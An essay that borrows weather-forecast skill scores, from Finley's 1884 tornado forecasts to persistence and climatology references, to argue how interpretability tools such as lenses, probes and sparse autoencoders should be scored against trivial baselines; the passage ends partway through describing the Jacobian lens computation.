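# Scoring interpretability tools against trivial baselines, as weather forecasts are scored against persistence

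## What is a skill score, and which tools would it judge?

A skill score measures how much better a forecast is than a simple one that anyone could make without studying the weather. Meteorologists have used such scores since the 1880s because the share of forecasts that come true depends on how predictable the weather was as well as on the forecaster. Researchers in interpretability, which tries to show what happens inside AI models, face a similar problem. A tool may give correct answers about a model only because the questions were easy, and researchers can't tell until they try a simpler method on the same questions.

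### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began to forecast tornadoes twice a day for eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States. He worked from surface weather maps and gave each district a plain verdict, favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. In July he published three months of results, which Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools into one table:

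| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

In forecasters' terms, Finley's 2,803 forecasts included 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct negatives. He was right 2,708 times, an accuracy of 96.6%.

Two months later the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert replied in the same journal. He pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" for every district on every occasion would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. In an August letter in *Science*, a writer who signed only as "G." had already joked that an "ignoramus in tornado studies" could predict no tornadoes all season and average 95%. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, date the discipline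 of checking forecasts from this exchange. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the passage in which Gilbert credits Finley with encouraging progress before naming the fallacy, which was treating a rare event and its absence as equally difficult to forecast.

The skill score puts Gilbert's comparison into one number:

skill score = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

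The top of the fraction is what the forecaster gained over the reference, the cheap method he has to beat. The bottom is everything there was to gain. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only equals the reference gets 0, and one who does worse gets a negative number. Where the score counts errors, a perfect score is 0 and the formula shrinks to

skill score = 1 − error / reference error

With "never a tornado" as the reference, Finley's skill is (2,708 − 2,752) / (2,803 − 2,752) = −44/51, or about −0.86. Counting errors gives the same score, 1 − 95/51, because Finley made 95 errors and always forecasting "no tornado" would have made 51.

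The pooled figure leaves out a lot of detail. Murphy also reprints Finley's counts by month and by the length of time each forecast covered, and the same calculation works for each row. Always forecasting "no tornado" makes exactly one error per tornado, so the reference error for each row is its number of tornadoes.

| Forecasts | Tornadoes | Finley's errors | Skill against "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
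| March, 8 hours | 13 | 44 | −2.38 |
| April, 8 hours | 14 | 17 | −0.21 |
| May, 8 hours | 14 | 8 | +0.43 |
| May, 16 hours | 10 | 26 | −1.60 |

In March, 37 of Finley's 43 tornado forecasts were false alarms. In the eight-hour forecasts for May, though, eight of his ten tornado forecasts came true, and he beat a constant forecast of "never". Gilbert had written that "never" would win in every period Finley published, which is true of each whole month but not of this row. The row is good evidence that a pooled score can differ greatly from the scores of its parts, but with only fourteen tornadoes, it is weak evidence that Finley was improving. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a World Meteorological Organization group that publishes a guide to scoring forecasts, warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples.

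### Three verdicts on one table

Finley's lower accuracy is weak evidence that he knew less about tornadoes than someone who never forecasts one, because plain accuracy counts misses and false alarms equally. Never forecasting a tornado produces 51 errors, all of them misses. Finley caught 28 of those 51 tornadoes, and his 95 errors were 23 misses and 72 false alarms. If a miss does as much harm as *w* false alarms, Finley does better when 28*w* exceeds 72, which means a missed tornado must be more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people living in a tornado's path would put the ratio higher.

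Gilbert changed the reference to a "random prognosticator" who issues as many tornado forecasts as Finley did but places them at random. Such a forecaster would expect 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 hits, against Finley's 28. Gilbert also left correct negatives out of the score. He subtracted the chance hits both from Finley's hits and from the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed, then divided the first result by the second to get 0.216.

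The *Heidke score* puts the same random forecaster into the general formula and keeps the correct negatives. Besides the 1.8 chance hits, the random forecaster gets about 2,653.8 correct negatives, so the reference score is 2,655.6:

(2,708 − 2,655.6) / (2,803 − 2,655.6) = 52.4 / 147.4 ≈ 0.36

Finley's Heidke score is +0.36, which CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from the Australian weather research centre, describes as a 36% improvement in accuracy over random chance. His score against "never" was −0.86. Both scores are based on the number of correct forecasts, but the random forecaster is easier to beat because it is right 94.7% of the time, while "never" is right 98.2% of the time. A forecaster can therefore have a respectable Heidke score and still be right less often than a constant forecast. The score is named after a 1926 paper, but the mathematician M. H.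 Doolittle had worked it out for Finley's table in 1888 and thought it worthless. He wrote that taking chance out of a percentage that mixed easy forecasts with hard ones only made the worthlessness harder to see.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the logician and philosopher, had taken another route in *Science* in November 1884. He supposed that an infallible forecaster makes some fraction *i* of the predictions and a blind one makes the rest, and he took *i* as the measure of success. If the blind forecaster says "tornado" with probability *q*, then:

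share of tornadoes forecast = i + (1 − i)q

share of quiet occasions with a false alarm = (1 − i)q

Subtracting the lower line from the upper eliminates *q* and gives the *Peirce score*, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here it is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026, or about 0.52. Finley's table is what one would expect if an oracle had made 52% of the forecasts and someone had made the rest at random, predicting a tornado about one time in eighteen.

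Peirce's formula changes the measure itself by giving the 51 tornado occasions, taken together, as much weight as the 2,752 quiet ones. Always forecasting "no tornado" is right on every quiet occasion and wrong on every tornado, so it scores 0, as does any other forecast that ignores the weather.

Researchers still disagree about which measure to trust. Ebert and Milne argue that the Peirce score is the only adequate one in the literature for rare and severe events, largely because it penalizes a miss more than a false alarm when events are rare. They compare two forecasters who each make 505 correct calls and six wrong ones. Forecaster A has five false alarms and one miss, while forecaster B has one false alarm and five misses. The Heidke score is 0.62 for both, but the Peirce score is 0.82 for A and 0.50 for B. B ranks higher if plain accuracy is scored against always forecasting "never".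 That baseline would make six errors on A's six events, the same number as A, so A's skill is 0. It would make ten errors on B's ten events, compared with B's six, so B's skill is 0.40.

The Joint Working Group sees a weakness in the property that Ebert and Milne praise. The group writes in its guide that the Peirce score gives too much weight to the hit rate when events are rare, so it may be more useful for common events. Resolving the disagreement requires knowing how much harm a miss does, which a table of counts doesn't show.

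### Persistence, climatology and forecasts in percentages

"Never a tornado" suits a rare event. For ordinary weather, forecasters have two standard references. *Persistence* is the forecast that the present state will continue, so if it is raining today, the forecast for tomorrow is rain. According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology (*persistence forecast*), it serves as a standard of comparison especially for very short ranges, where the weather has had little time to change. *Climatology* ignores today's weather and gives the long-run average or frequency, based solely on a region's climate statistics (Glossary of Meteorology, *Climatological forecast*). If it rains on 30% of days at this time of year, the climatological forecast is a 30% chance of rain every day.

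A forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong on a given day, so hits and misses no longer serve. The usual measure is the *Brier score*: take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the difference, and average over all days. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. Take three invented days, after a dry Sunday, with the squared errors in brackets:

| Day | Outcome | Forecaster | Climatology | Persistence |
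|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | rain | 80% (0.04) | 30% (0.49) | 0% (1.00) |
| Tuesday | dry | 30% (0.09) | 30% (0.09) | 100% (1.00) |
| Wednesday | dry | 10% (0.01) | 30% (0.09) | 0% (0.00) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.047** | **0.223** | **0.667** |

The *Brier skill score* is the error form of the skill formula, with Brier scores as the errors. The forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.047/0.223, or 0.79, against climatology and 0.93 against persistence. The same three forecasts score higher against persistence because it is the weaker reference. Murphy's *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (1992) reports general agreement that the more accurate naive method should be the reference. A colleague who gave 50% every day would have a Brier score of 0.25, where 1 is the worst possible, and a skill of −0.12 against climatology.

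Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. His example has ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. The forecasts score 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% scores 0.42. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those of the present two-class version, but the skill is 0.55 either way because the doubling cancels in the ratio.

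The Brier score, like accuracy, can make forecasts of rare events look better than they are. Tornadoes occurred in 1.8% of the cases Finley forecast. A constant forecast of 1.8% would have a Brier score of 0.018, which looks close to perfect but requires no knowledge of any particular day. Finley's yes-or-no forecasts, treated as probabilities of 100% and 0%, score 0.034, which gives a skill score of −0.90 relative to the constant forecast.

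Finley would have scored better if he had stated the same judgements as probabilities. A tornado followed 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts and 23 of his 2,703 other forecasts, or 0.85%. Had he said "28%" and "0.85%" on those occasions, his Brier score would have been 0.0153 and his skill against the constant forecast of 1.8% would have been +0.14. These figures use hindsight, since he could not have known those frequencies in the spring of 1884, but the constant forecast has the same advantage. Finley did have information about tornadoes, and much of his poor score came from reducing it to a yes or a no.

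### The inside of a language model, and four kinds of tool

A language model predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens so far. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which process text in a stack of layers. The transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position, and each layer adds an update to it. This vector is called the *residual stream*. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden behaviour that fine-tuning has put into a model, writes it as h with two indices, one for the layer and one for the position. Such vectors and the other numbers a model computes while processing text are its *activations*.

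Only the last vector directly produces the output. After the final layer, the model normalises this vector, which mainly adjusts its scale, and multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which compares how models register dangerous requests, places the final normalisation immediately before the unembedding.

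Everything before the last layer is a vector with no official reading. Interpretability tools try to supply one.

A *lens* turns an intermediate vector into a ranked list of tokens. The simplest, the *logit lens*, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding directly to that vector. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on where uncertainty arises in language models, notes that this implicitly treats the remaining layers "as the identity", meaning that they leave their input unchanged. We can call this *identity transport*. It corresponds to a persistence forecast, since both assume no change. More elaborate lenses first move the vector to where the later layers would, on average, have taken it. The *Jacobian lens* does this with a matrix that describes how small changes at one layer affect the last, averaged over many texts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*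 (2026) explains that multiplying this matrix by the unembedding gives one direction in the residual stream for each vocabulary token.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations, such as whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. In the course lecture *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) classifies probes as representational evidence, meaning that a successful probe indicates that the activations contain the information but doesn't show whether the model uses it.

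*Attribution methods* score how much each part of the input, or each component of the model, contributed to a given output. If a model classifies a film review as negative, for example, an attribution method might give a high score to the word "tedious" and a low score to "the".

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to one thing a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

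Scoring any of these tools requires a *verification target*, a known quantity against which the tool's output can be judged right or wrong. Weather forecasters usually get theirs by waiting to see what happens, but their observations can be incomplete. Finley conceded that reports from some 800 stations were too sparse to cover his districts, so a few of his 72 false alarms may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody saw. A suitable target is harder to find for interpretability tools. *Silent Alarm* warns that a Jacobian lens readout lists content the model could put into words and is not a prediction of the next token. Scoring that list against the token the model actually produced would test the lens on something it was not built to do.

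Suppose the target is settled, and a lens places the right token in its top ten predictions 40% of the time. If identity transport manages 38% on the same texts, the lens has a skill of 0.02/0.62, or about 0.03, so fitting it added almost nothing. If identity transport manages only 5%, the same 40% gives a skill of 0.37. Probes can have the same problem as Finley's forecasts. If 51 of 2,803 answers are deceptive, a probe that detects deception with 96.6% accuracy does worse than a program that always prints "honest", which is 98.2% accurate.

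Attribution maps and SAE dictionaries often come with no percentage, only explanations that look sensible, but plausibility needs a baseline as much as accuracy does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that predicted social emotions. The paper argues that attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which contain no learned mechanism to explain. If judges find 90% of a tool's explanations of a trained model convincing, that figure alone doesn't show the tool's skill. If they find 85% convincing on a random model, the tool has closed a third of the gap between that baseline and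 100%, but if they find 90% convincing there too, it has closed none of it.

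## Which references must be beaten, in forecasting and in interpretability?

Finley's tornado forecasts scored −0.86 against a reference that always predicts no tornado and +0.36 against a random forecaster, so whoever chooses the reference can strongly influence the score. Forecasters limit that influence by using the most accurate simple method as the reference. Algebra for a single series, such as the daily temperature in one town, shows how much the choice matters.

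### The errors of the cheap forecasts

Let X₀ be today's departure from the long-run average and X₁ the departure on the target day. Both have variance σ², which is the average squared departure, and their correlation is ρ, so the average of X₀X₁ is ρσ². Persistence forecasts X₀, and its average squared error is

average of (X₁ − X₀)² = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Climatology forecasts a departure of zero. Its error is the average of X₁², or σ².

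A third method shrinks today's departure towards the average before carrying it forward. If it forecasts kX₀, its error is σ²(1 − 2kρ + k²), which is smallest when k = ρ. Meteorologists call the forecast ρX₀ *damped persistence*, and its error is

σ²(1 − 2ρ² + ρ²) = σ²(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the town is 10 degrees warmer than normal today and ρ is 0.8. Persistence forecasts 10 degrees above normal, climatology forecasts normal, and damped persistence forecasts 8 above. The skill of a weather model with a squared error of 0.30σ² depends on which of these forecasts it is scored against. The table also includes a forecast drawn at random from past weather, which has a squared error of 2σ² because it is unrelated to the actual weather.

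| Reference | Squared error | Skill of the weather model |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from past weather | 2.00σ² | 0.85 |
| Climatology | 1.00σ² | 0.70 |
| Persistence | 0.40σ² | 0.25 |
| Damped persistence | 0.36σ² | 0.17 |

In *Predictability experiments with persistence forecasts in a red-noise atmosphere*, Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm (1994) explain the gap between the last two rows. They split the error of persistence into a random part, σ²(1 − ρ²), and a systematic part, σ²(1 − ρ)², which here are 0.36σ² and 0.04σ². The systematic part arises because persistence does not account for the tendency of unusual weather to drift back to normal, and damping removes it. Damped persistence therefore has a skill of 0.10 against plain persistence, although it uses only today's reading and two long-run statistics.

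The ranking changes with the lead time, the interval between issuing a forecast and the moment it refers to. Fraedrich and Ziehmann-Schlumbohm used an artificial atmosphere in which each departure is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. If the fraction is 0.8, the correlation with today is 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two, and so on. The errors, in units of σ², are then:

| Steps ahead | Correlation with today | Persistence | Climatology | Damped persistence |
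|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

At a lead time of zero, persistence repeats the observation and has no error, so it is hard to beat at short lead times. *Transferable Dual-Stream Representations for Mesoscale-Preserving Sea Surface Temperature Downscaling* (2026), a paper on sharpening maps of ocean temperature, warns that a model can get a very low error by copying persistence, since the sea surface changes so little from day to day. At long lead times today's weather is nearly irrelevant, but persistence still predicts today's full departure from the average, so its error climbs towards 2σ², the same as for a random draw. Climatology has the lower error once the correlation falls below one half, which happens after 3.1 steps in this example.

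Real weather follows roughly the same pattern, though the crossing point depends on how good the climatology is. *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for machine-learned forecasts, tested two versions of climatology on a standard measure of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. One was a single average over all dates, and the other was a separate average for each calendar week. Five days ahead, persistence had a root-mean-square error of 1,033, the single average 1,075 and the weekly average 816. The errors of persistence and the weekly average were equal at some point between one and two days ahead. A simple neural network had an error of 757 at five days, which is 30% below the single average but only 7% below the weekly one.

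### The best cheap method is often a mixture

Damped persistence is a weighted average, with weight ρ on today's value and 1 − ρ on the long-run mean. In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Murphy showed that the best such average is more accurate than either today's value or the long-run mean alone, so forecasts scored against it get lower skill scores. He noted that meteorologists had known about this advantage for some 30 years but had hardly used the average when scoring forecasts.

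The World Meteorological Organization later wrote part of this into its rules for forecasts from a month to two years ahead. The 2007 text of its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* makes climatology the standard reference and recommends damped persistence as an optional second reference for an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. It never recommends ordinary persistence for scores based on squared error, because forecasts beat it too easily. It also describes damped persistence as unsuitable for seasonal forecasts outside the tropics, because year-to-year variation there changes character between seasons.

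A stronger reference can change how skilful a field's forecasts appear, as it did for the El Niño of 1997–98. *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) compared twelve forecasting models with persistence and with ENSO-CLIPER, a set of regression equations built from past El Niños, present conditions and recent trends. Most of the equations use two predictors or fewer. Over the whole event, nearly all the models beat persistence, but none beat ENSO-CLIPER at lead times of up to eight months.

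One of the twelve was a detailed physical model from the US National Center for Environmental Prediction. Calculated from the errors Landsea and Knaff list, its skill against persistence at a lead of six to eight months was 0.49 when the El Niño began and 0.48 when it ended. Against ENSO-CLIPER, its skill was 0.31 and −2.49. At the end of the event, the model's error of 1.43 °C looked good beside persistence's 2.73 °C, but ENSO-CLIPER's regression equations were off by only 0.41 °C. Each skill score rests on just two three-month forecasts and is weak evidence of the model's general quality, but the contrast between the two references is too large to ignore.

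Some forecasters object to treating persistence as worth nothing, because it is an ingredient of good forecasts. The seasonal forecasts that Barnston (2010) describes set sea temperatures outside the tropics by damped persistence of the previous month's departures. Subtracting persistence from such a forecast removes something that benefits its users. Landsea and Knaff deal with this by separating usefulness from skill. They call an El Niño forecast useful if its typical error is below about 1 °C in the main index region, and skilful if it beats ENSO-CLIPER. By those definitions, ENSO-CLIPER itself is useful but has no skill. The objection is a good reason not to read zero skill as "worthless", but it doesn't affect what the score was designed to test, which is whether the extra machinery improves on the reference.

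### False skill from pooling

Even the right kind of reference can mislead if researchers compute it over too broad a sample. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than state each island's usual odds. They simulated 40,000 days of temperatures and random forecasts on each island and scored all the forecasts together. The measured skill rose as the difference between the two climates grew, although nobody on either island could predict the next day's weather.

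A version with round numbers shows why. Suppose the temperature rises above zero on 90% of days on the warm island and 10% on the cold one, and the forecasters always forecast 90% and 10% respectively. Their Brier score is 0.09. The pooled frequency is 50%, and a constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, so the reported skill is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. Each forecaster has a skill of 0 when scored against their own island's frequency.

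Hamill and Juras found the same inflation in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States, using January and February from 1979 to 2003. They used the modern form of the score Gilbert devised for Finley's tornado forecasts. The score was 0.415 with all locations in one table, but about 0.28 when they sorted locations into six groups by how often it rained and averaged the groups' scores.

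Pooling also makes the score depend mostly on the places where the event is frequent. They demonstrated this with good forecasts for one island, where the event happened on 26% of days, and useless forecasts for another, where it happened on about 2%. Scored separately, the forecasts got 0.53 and 0.00, but the pooled score was 0.50 because nearly all the hits came from the first island.

Interpretability researchers can run into both problems when they combine datasets. Suppose a probe has to detect true statements, and 90% of the geography statements are true but only 10% of the medical ones. A probe that recognises only the topic can get the same false skill of 0.64. A deception detector that works on one common kind of lie and fails on a rare one will get a pooled score close to its score on the common kind. Hamill and Juras advise calculating skill within groups that have similar frequencies,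 and checking that climatology scores zero before scoring anything else. For a probe, the corresponding check would be to run the scoring code on a classifier whose only input is the dataset each question came from.

### Persistence and climatology inside a language model

Researchers outside meteorology already use the skill score. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) applied it to explanation methods in climate science, with a random explanation as the reference, in *Finding the right XAI method*. Matching persistence and climatology to particular interpretability methods is an analogy that goes beyond their work, and it is most exact for lenses.

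Identity transport, which leaves a vector unchanged, is the equivalent of persistence, and the number of layers still to come is the equivalent of lead time. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how attention makes hidden information readable, notes that the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens when its matrix is the identity matrix. At the last layer, the lead time is zero and the two lenses give the same output. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which uses lenses on AI agents that give in to a majority, excludes that layer from every range it analyses.

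Persistence works across layers for the same reason it works for weather. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so much of the old vector is still there. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that an early layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Only the last layers have to align with the unembedding. An early vector may therefore hold much information that decodes to nonsense under identity transport.

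Damped persistence also has a counterpart, a linear regression from an early layer to a later one. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023), a paper on skipping layers, runs many texts through a model and records the vector at a random position in each text, at both layers. It then fits the matrix A that minimizes the squared distance between A × (early vector) and the later vector. If the vectors had only one component, measured from its average, and the same variance at both layers, A would be the number ρ and the method would be damped persistence. Because A could be the identity matrix, the regression can't have a larger squared error than identity transport on the texts used for fitting. A smaller error on new texts would be a real gain, and *One Jump Is All You Need* (2025) reports that such fitted maps do much better than identity transport, which it calls an "identity shortcut". This regression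 is the harder reference for a more elaborate lens to beat, as ENSO-CLIPER was for the El Niño models.

Climatology corresponds to a fixed list of the most common tokens, used whatever the text. A researcher can find these tokens by counting them in a corpus, or by taking a lens that consists of a matrix and a constant vector, the *bias*, and keeping only the bias. The *tuned lens*, which trains such a map for each layer to match the model's final output, can supply this bias. The lens in the earlier example places the right token in its top ten 40% of the time and has a skill of 0.37 against identity transport. If the ten most common tokens make up 25% of the text, a fixed list of them is right 25% of the time, and the lens's skill against that list is only 0.15/0.75, or 0.20.

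If the analogy holds, token frequencies should be the harder reference to beat in early layers, where the lead time is long, and identity transport should be harder to beat in late layers. A fair test of a lens would then need to compare it with both references at every layer.

For a probe, the equivalent of climatology is always predicting the majority class if the probe gives yes-or-no answers, or the overall class frequency if it gives probabilities. A sharper version uses the frequency within each topic or dataset, like the weekly averages in *WeatherBench*.

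### References without a close counterpart in weather

The remaining references address doubts that forecasters seldom have. A modern language model's residual stream has thousands of components, and a tool with many adjustable parts may find something in it by luck. A *random map* tests for this by replacing the fitted matrix, direction or dictionary with a random one. Beating it is only a minimum requirement, because it is easy to beat for the same reason that a random draw is the easiest reference to beat in the table of skill scores. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research says that random chance is usually not the best comparison for a weather forecast, and the same applies here.

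An *untrained network* is a more demanding control for many claims. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this on a small scale with BERT, an older language model, using randomly set weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a simple probe to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe's accuracy on held-out sentences was far enough above chance to look like a finding. A random network still passes on traces of the words it receives, and words like "awful" are enough to reveal the sentiment. According to the paper, the hardest cases are results that look large compared with chance but are ordinary for a randomised network.

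The same paper suggests other controls, such as resetting a single block of layers, rotating the activations at random and using a partly trained model. These test different things. For example, resetting one block can show whether a result depends on what that block learned, but using a fully random network can't.

*Raw neurons* are the model's individual units, untransformed. They are the natural reference for a sparse autoencoder, whose learned dictionary is supposed to be easier to understand than the neurons. A *text-only reference* does not use the model's activations. Examples include a word-counting classifier and another language model that reads the transcript and answers the same question as the probe. If deceptive answers in a test set tend to be short and vague, a text-only reference can detect them.

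| Reference | What it costs | Explanation it rules out when a tool beats it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transport | One normalisation and one multiplication by the unembedding | The answer was already legible, and the fitted lens added nothing |
| Regression from early to late layers | One linear fit per layer | The gain came from correcting the average drift between layers |
| Token frequencies or bias alone | A count over some text, or a constant vector | The lens lists common tokens whatever the text |
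| Majority class or overall frequency | A count of the labels | The labels were lopsided, so guessing did well |
| Random map | A few draws of random numbers | Any matrix, direction or dictionary of that size would have done |
| Untrained network | A complete rerun of the tool on random weights | The result came from the architecture or the input, with no need for learning |
| Raw neurons | Nothing beyond recording activations | The model's own units were just as good as the learned dictionary |
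| Text-only reference | A small classifier, or a prompt to another model | The text gave the answer away, so nobody needed to look inside |

EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a training page for forecasters, describes the usual standard forecast as one that takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. The interpretability references fit this description less well. Rerunning an experiment on an untrained network can take as much compute as the original, and a large language model reading a transcript may use more than the probe it competes with. Anyone who reports that a probe lost to a language model should therefore also report how much compute each used.

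Murphy's rule of taking the most accurate reference also needs an amendment. In weather forecasting, all the candidate references forecast the same thing, so accuracy can decide between them. In interpretability, a researcher has to identify which references are relevant to the claim, then take the most accurate of those. Showing that a sarcasm probe found something the model learned requires a comparison with the untrained network, even if a text-only classifier is more accurate. The text-only classifier is the relevant reference when the researcher is offering the probe as a sarcasm detector.

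A slightly better simple method than the first that comes to mind is also worth trying. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) measured skill as how much more of the variation a complex procedure explained than a simple one, and found a median of 0.01. The complex procedure had unusually high skill for one outcome, but the researchers then nearly matched it with a model that used two well-chosen features.

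Finally, a strong reference can make scores harder to compare. Mittermaier (2008), in *The Potential Impact of Using Persistence as a Reference Forecast*, tested the British Met Office's forecasts of rain, cloud and visibility. She found that persistence was harder to beat than a random reference, but that it also made scores vary with how persistent the weather was. Identity transport can likewise do better on one language model than on another, so a lens that is equally accurate on both can have far more skill on the one where identity transport does worse.

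### Where the analogy breaks

A researcher with access to a language model can run the remaining layers and get the final output exactly, whereas a weather forecaster can't run the atmosphere forward. Every lens is therefore a worse forecast of the model's next token than running the model itself. An early guess still has practical value when the aim is to skip layers and save computation. Otherwise the next token serves as a check on whether the lens reads the vector properly, and a high score is only as interesting as the connection between predicting the token and reading the vector properly.

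The distance between layers has no natural unit, either. Temperatures on different days can be compared in degrees, but *Gathered, Not Admitted* shows that multiplying the residual stream by a different positive number at each depth can leave the function the network computes unchanged. This rescaling would change the squared distance between an early and a late vector, and therefore the apparent error of persistence. It would not change the logit lens's ranking of tokens in models whose normalisation simply rescales a vector to a standard size. Skill scores for lenses are therefore safer when they use ranks or probabilities after normalisation.

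A "no change" forecast can hold different things constant. *TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for tropical cyclones, defines persistence as the storm continuing at the same speed and in the same direction. A forecast that kept the storm in the same place would be far easier to beat. Identity transport resembles this second kind of forecast, because it keeps the vector fixed and ignores the direction in which recent layers were moving it.

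The most serious difference is in what researchers treat as the truth when they score a tool. Weather records have errors too. In *WeatherBench*, the European weather centre's operational model had a larger five-day rainfall error than weekly climatology (2.59 mm against 2.32 mm), but Rasp and colleagues caution that the rainfall data they used as truth often differ greatly from observations. Still, rain either falls or it doesn't, and the Joint Working Group explains that forecasters can usually ignore observation errors when these are much smaller than forecast errors. Researchers can't make that comparison for "what this activation represents" unless they have an independent way to measure it.

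Two plausible measures of how strongly a concept is present may disagree even for a single lens. *Gathered, Not Admitted* compared a concept's rank in the Jacobian lens's list with its weight in a reconstruction of the activation from a small number of lens directions. The correlation between them was only 0.24, and the weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A tool could therefore have high skill on one measure and none on the other.

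Tools also measure different things. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate which token comes next, while the Jacobian lens describes how the present vector influences outputs. Suppose a model has to name the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands. It may first work out "Japan" and then "yen". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reports a criticism from the Jacobian lens's developers that the tuned lens tends to go straight to the final answer on such questions, which raises its score if the target is "yen" and lowers it if the target is "Japan". The choice of target can therefore decide which lens has skill before anyone chooses a reference.

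The reference for a causal claim should also be an intervention. If changing the activations along some direction makes a model more polite, that change should be compared with one of the same size along a random direction, because any large disturbance may alter the output. A written description, such as "this direction responds to legal language", should predict when the direction is active better than a description written for a different direction does. A majority-class reference isn't useful for testing either kind of claim.

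*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. This remains a problem even with a good target and a strong reference. For instance, two different sets of components may each be enough to produce a behaviour, so both circuits get a perfect score even though they contradict each other as "the" explanation. Controls such as randomised networks help when a researcher has measured one thing and claimed another, but they can't choose between two explanations that beat them by the same margin. When too many models fit the same data, the paper recommends restricting the explanations allowed, for example by preferring smaller ones. When the network has several redundant ways of producing a behaviour, it recommends more targeted interventions, such as disabling two pathways together after disabling each alone has changed nothing.

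## Do lenses beat leaving the hidden state unchanged?

The logit lens leaves the hidden state unchanged (identity transport), so it is the "no change" forecast that a fitted lens has to beat. The tuned lens is better than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token, but worse at showing the unspoken steps in the model's reasoning. The Jacobian lens shows those steps better than the logit lens does, but is worse at predicting the next token.

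### One formula for three lenses

All three lenses fit one formula:

softmax(W_U · norm(A h + b))

Here h is the residual-stream vector at some layer, A is a square matrix and b is the bias. The normalisation and the unembedding W_U are the model's own. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation and treats the logit lens as the special case where A is the identity matrix I and b is zero.

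| Lens | A | b | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | I | 0 | Nothing to fit |
| Tuned lens | Learned for each layer | Learned for each layer | Training to match the model's final output |
| Jacobian lens | Average Jacobian for each layer | 0 | Measuring how small changes at that layer affect the final vector |

The blogger nostalgebraist described the logit lens in *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that it worked on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced the tuned lens, which is trained to minimise the *KL divergence* between the model's final token probabilities and the lens's. The KL divergence is the average over tokens of log(model's probability / lens's probability), weighted by the model's probability. It is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The tuned lens predicted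 the output better than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the change in one component of the final vector per small change in one component of an earlier vector. The computation has four steps:

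1. Run the model on a text and store the residual-stream vector at every layer and position.
2. Choose one component of the final vector and work backwards through the network. This shows how much a small change in each earlier component would move the chosen one, at the same position and at later ones. These sensitivities form one row of the matrix.
3. Repeat for every component of the final vector.
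4. Average the matrix over the positions in the text, then over many texts.

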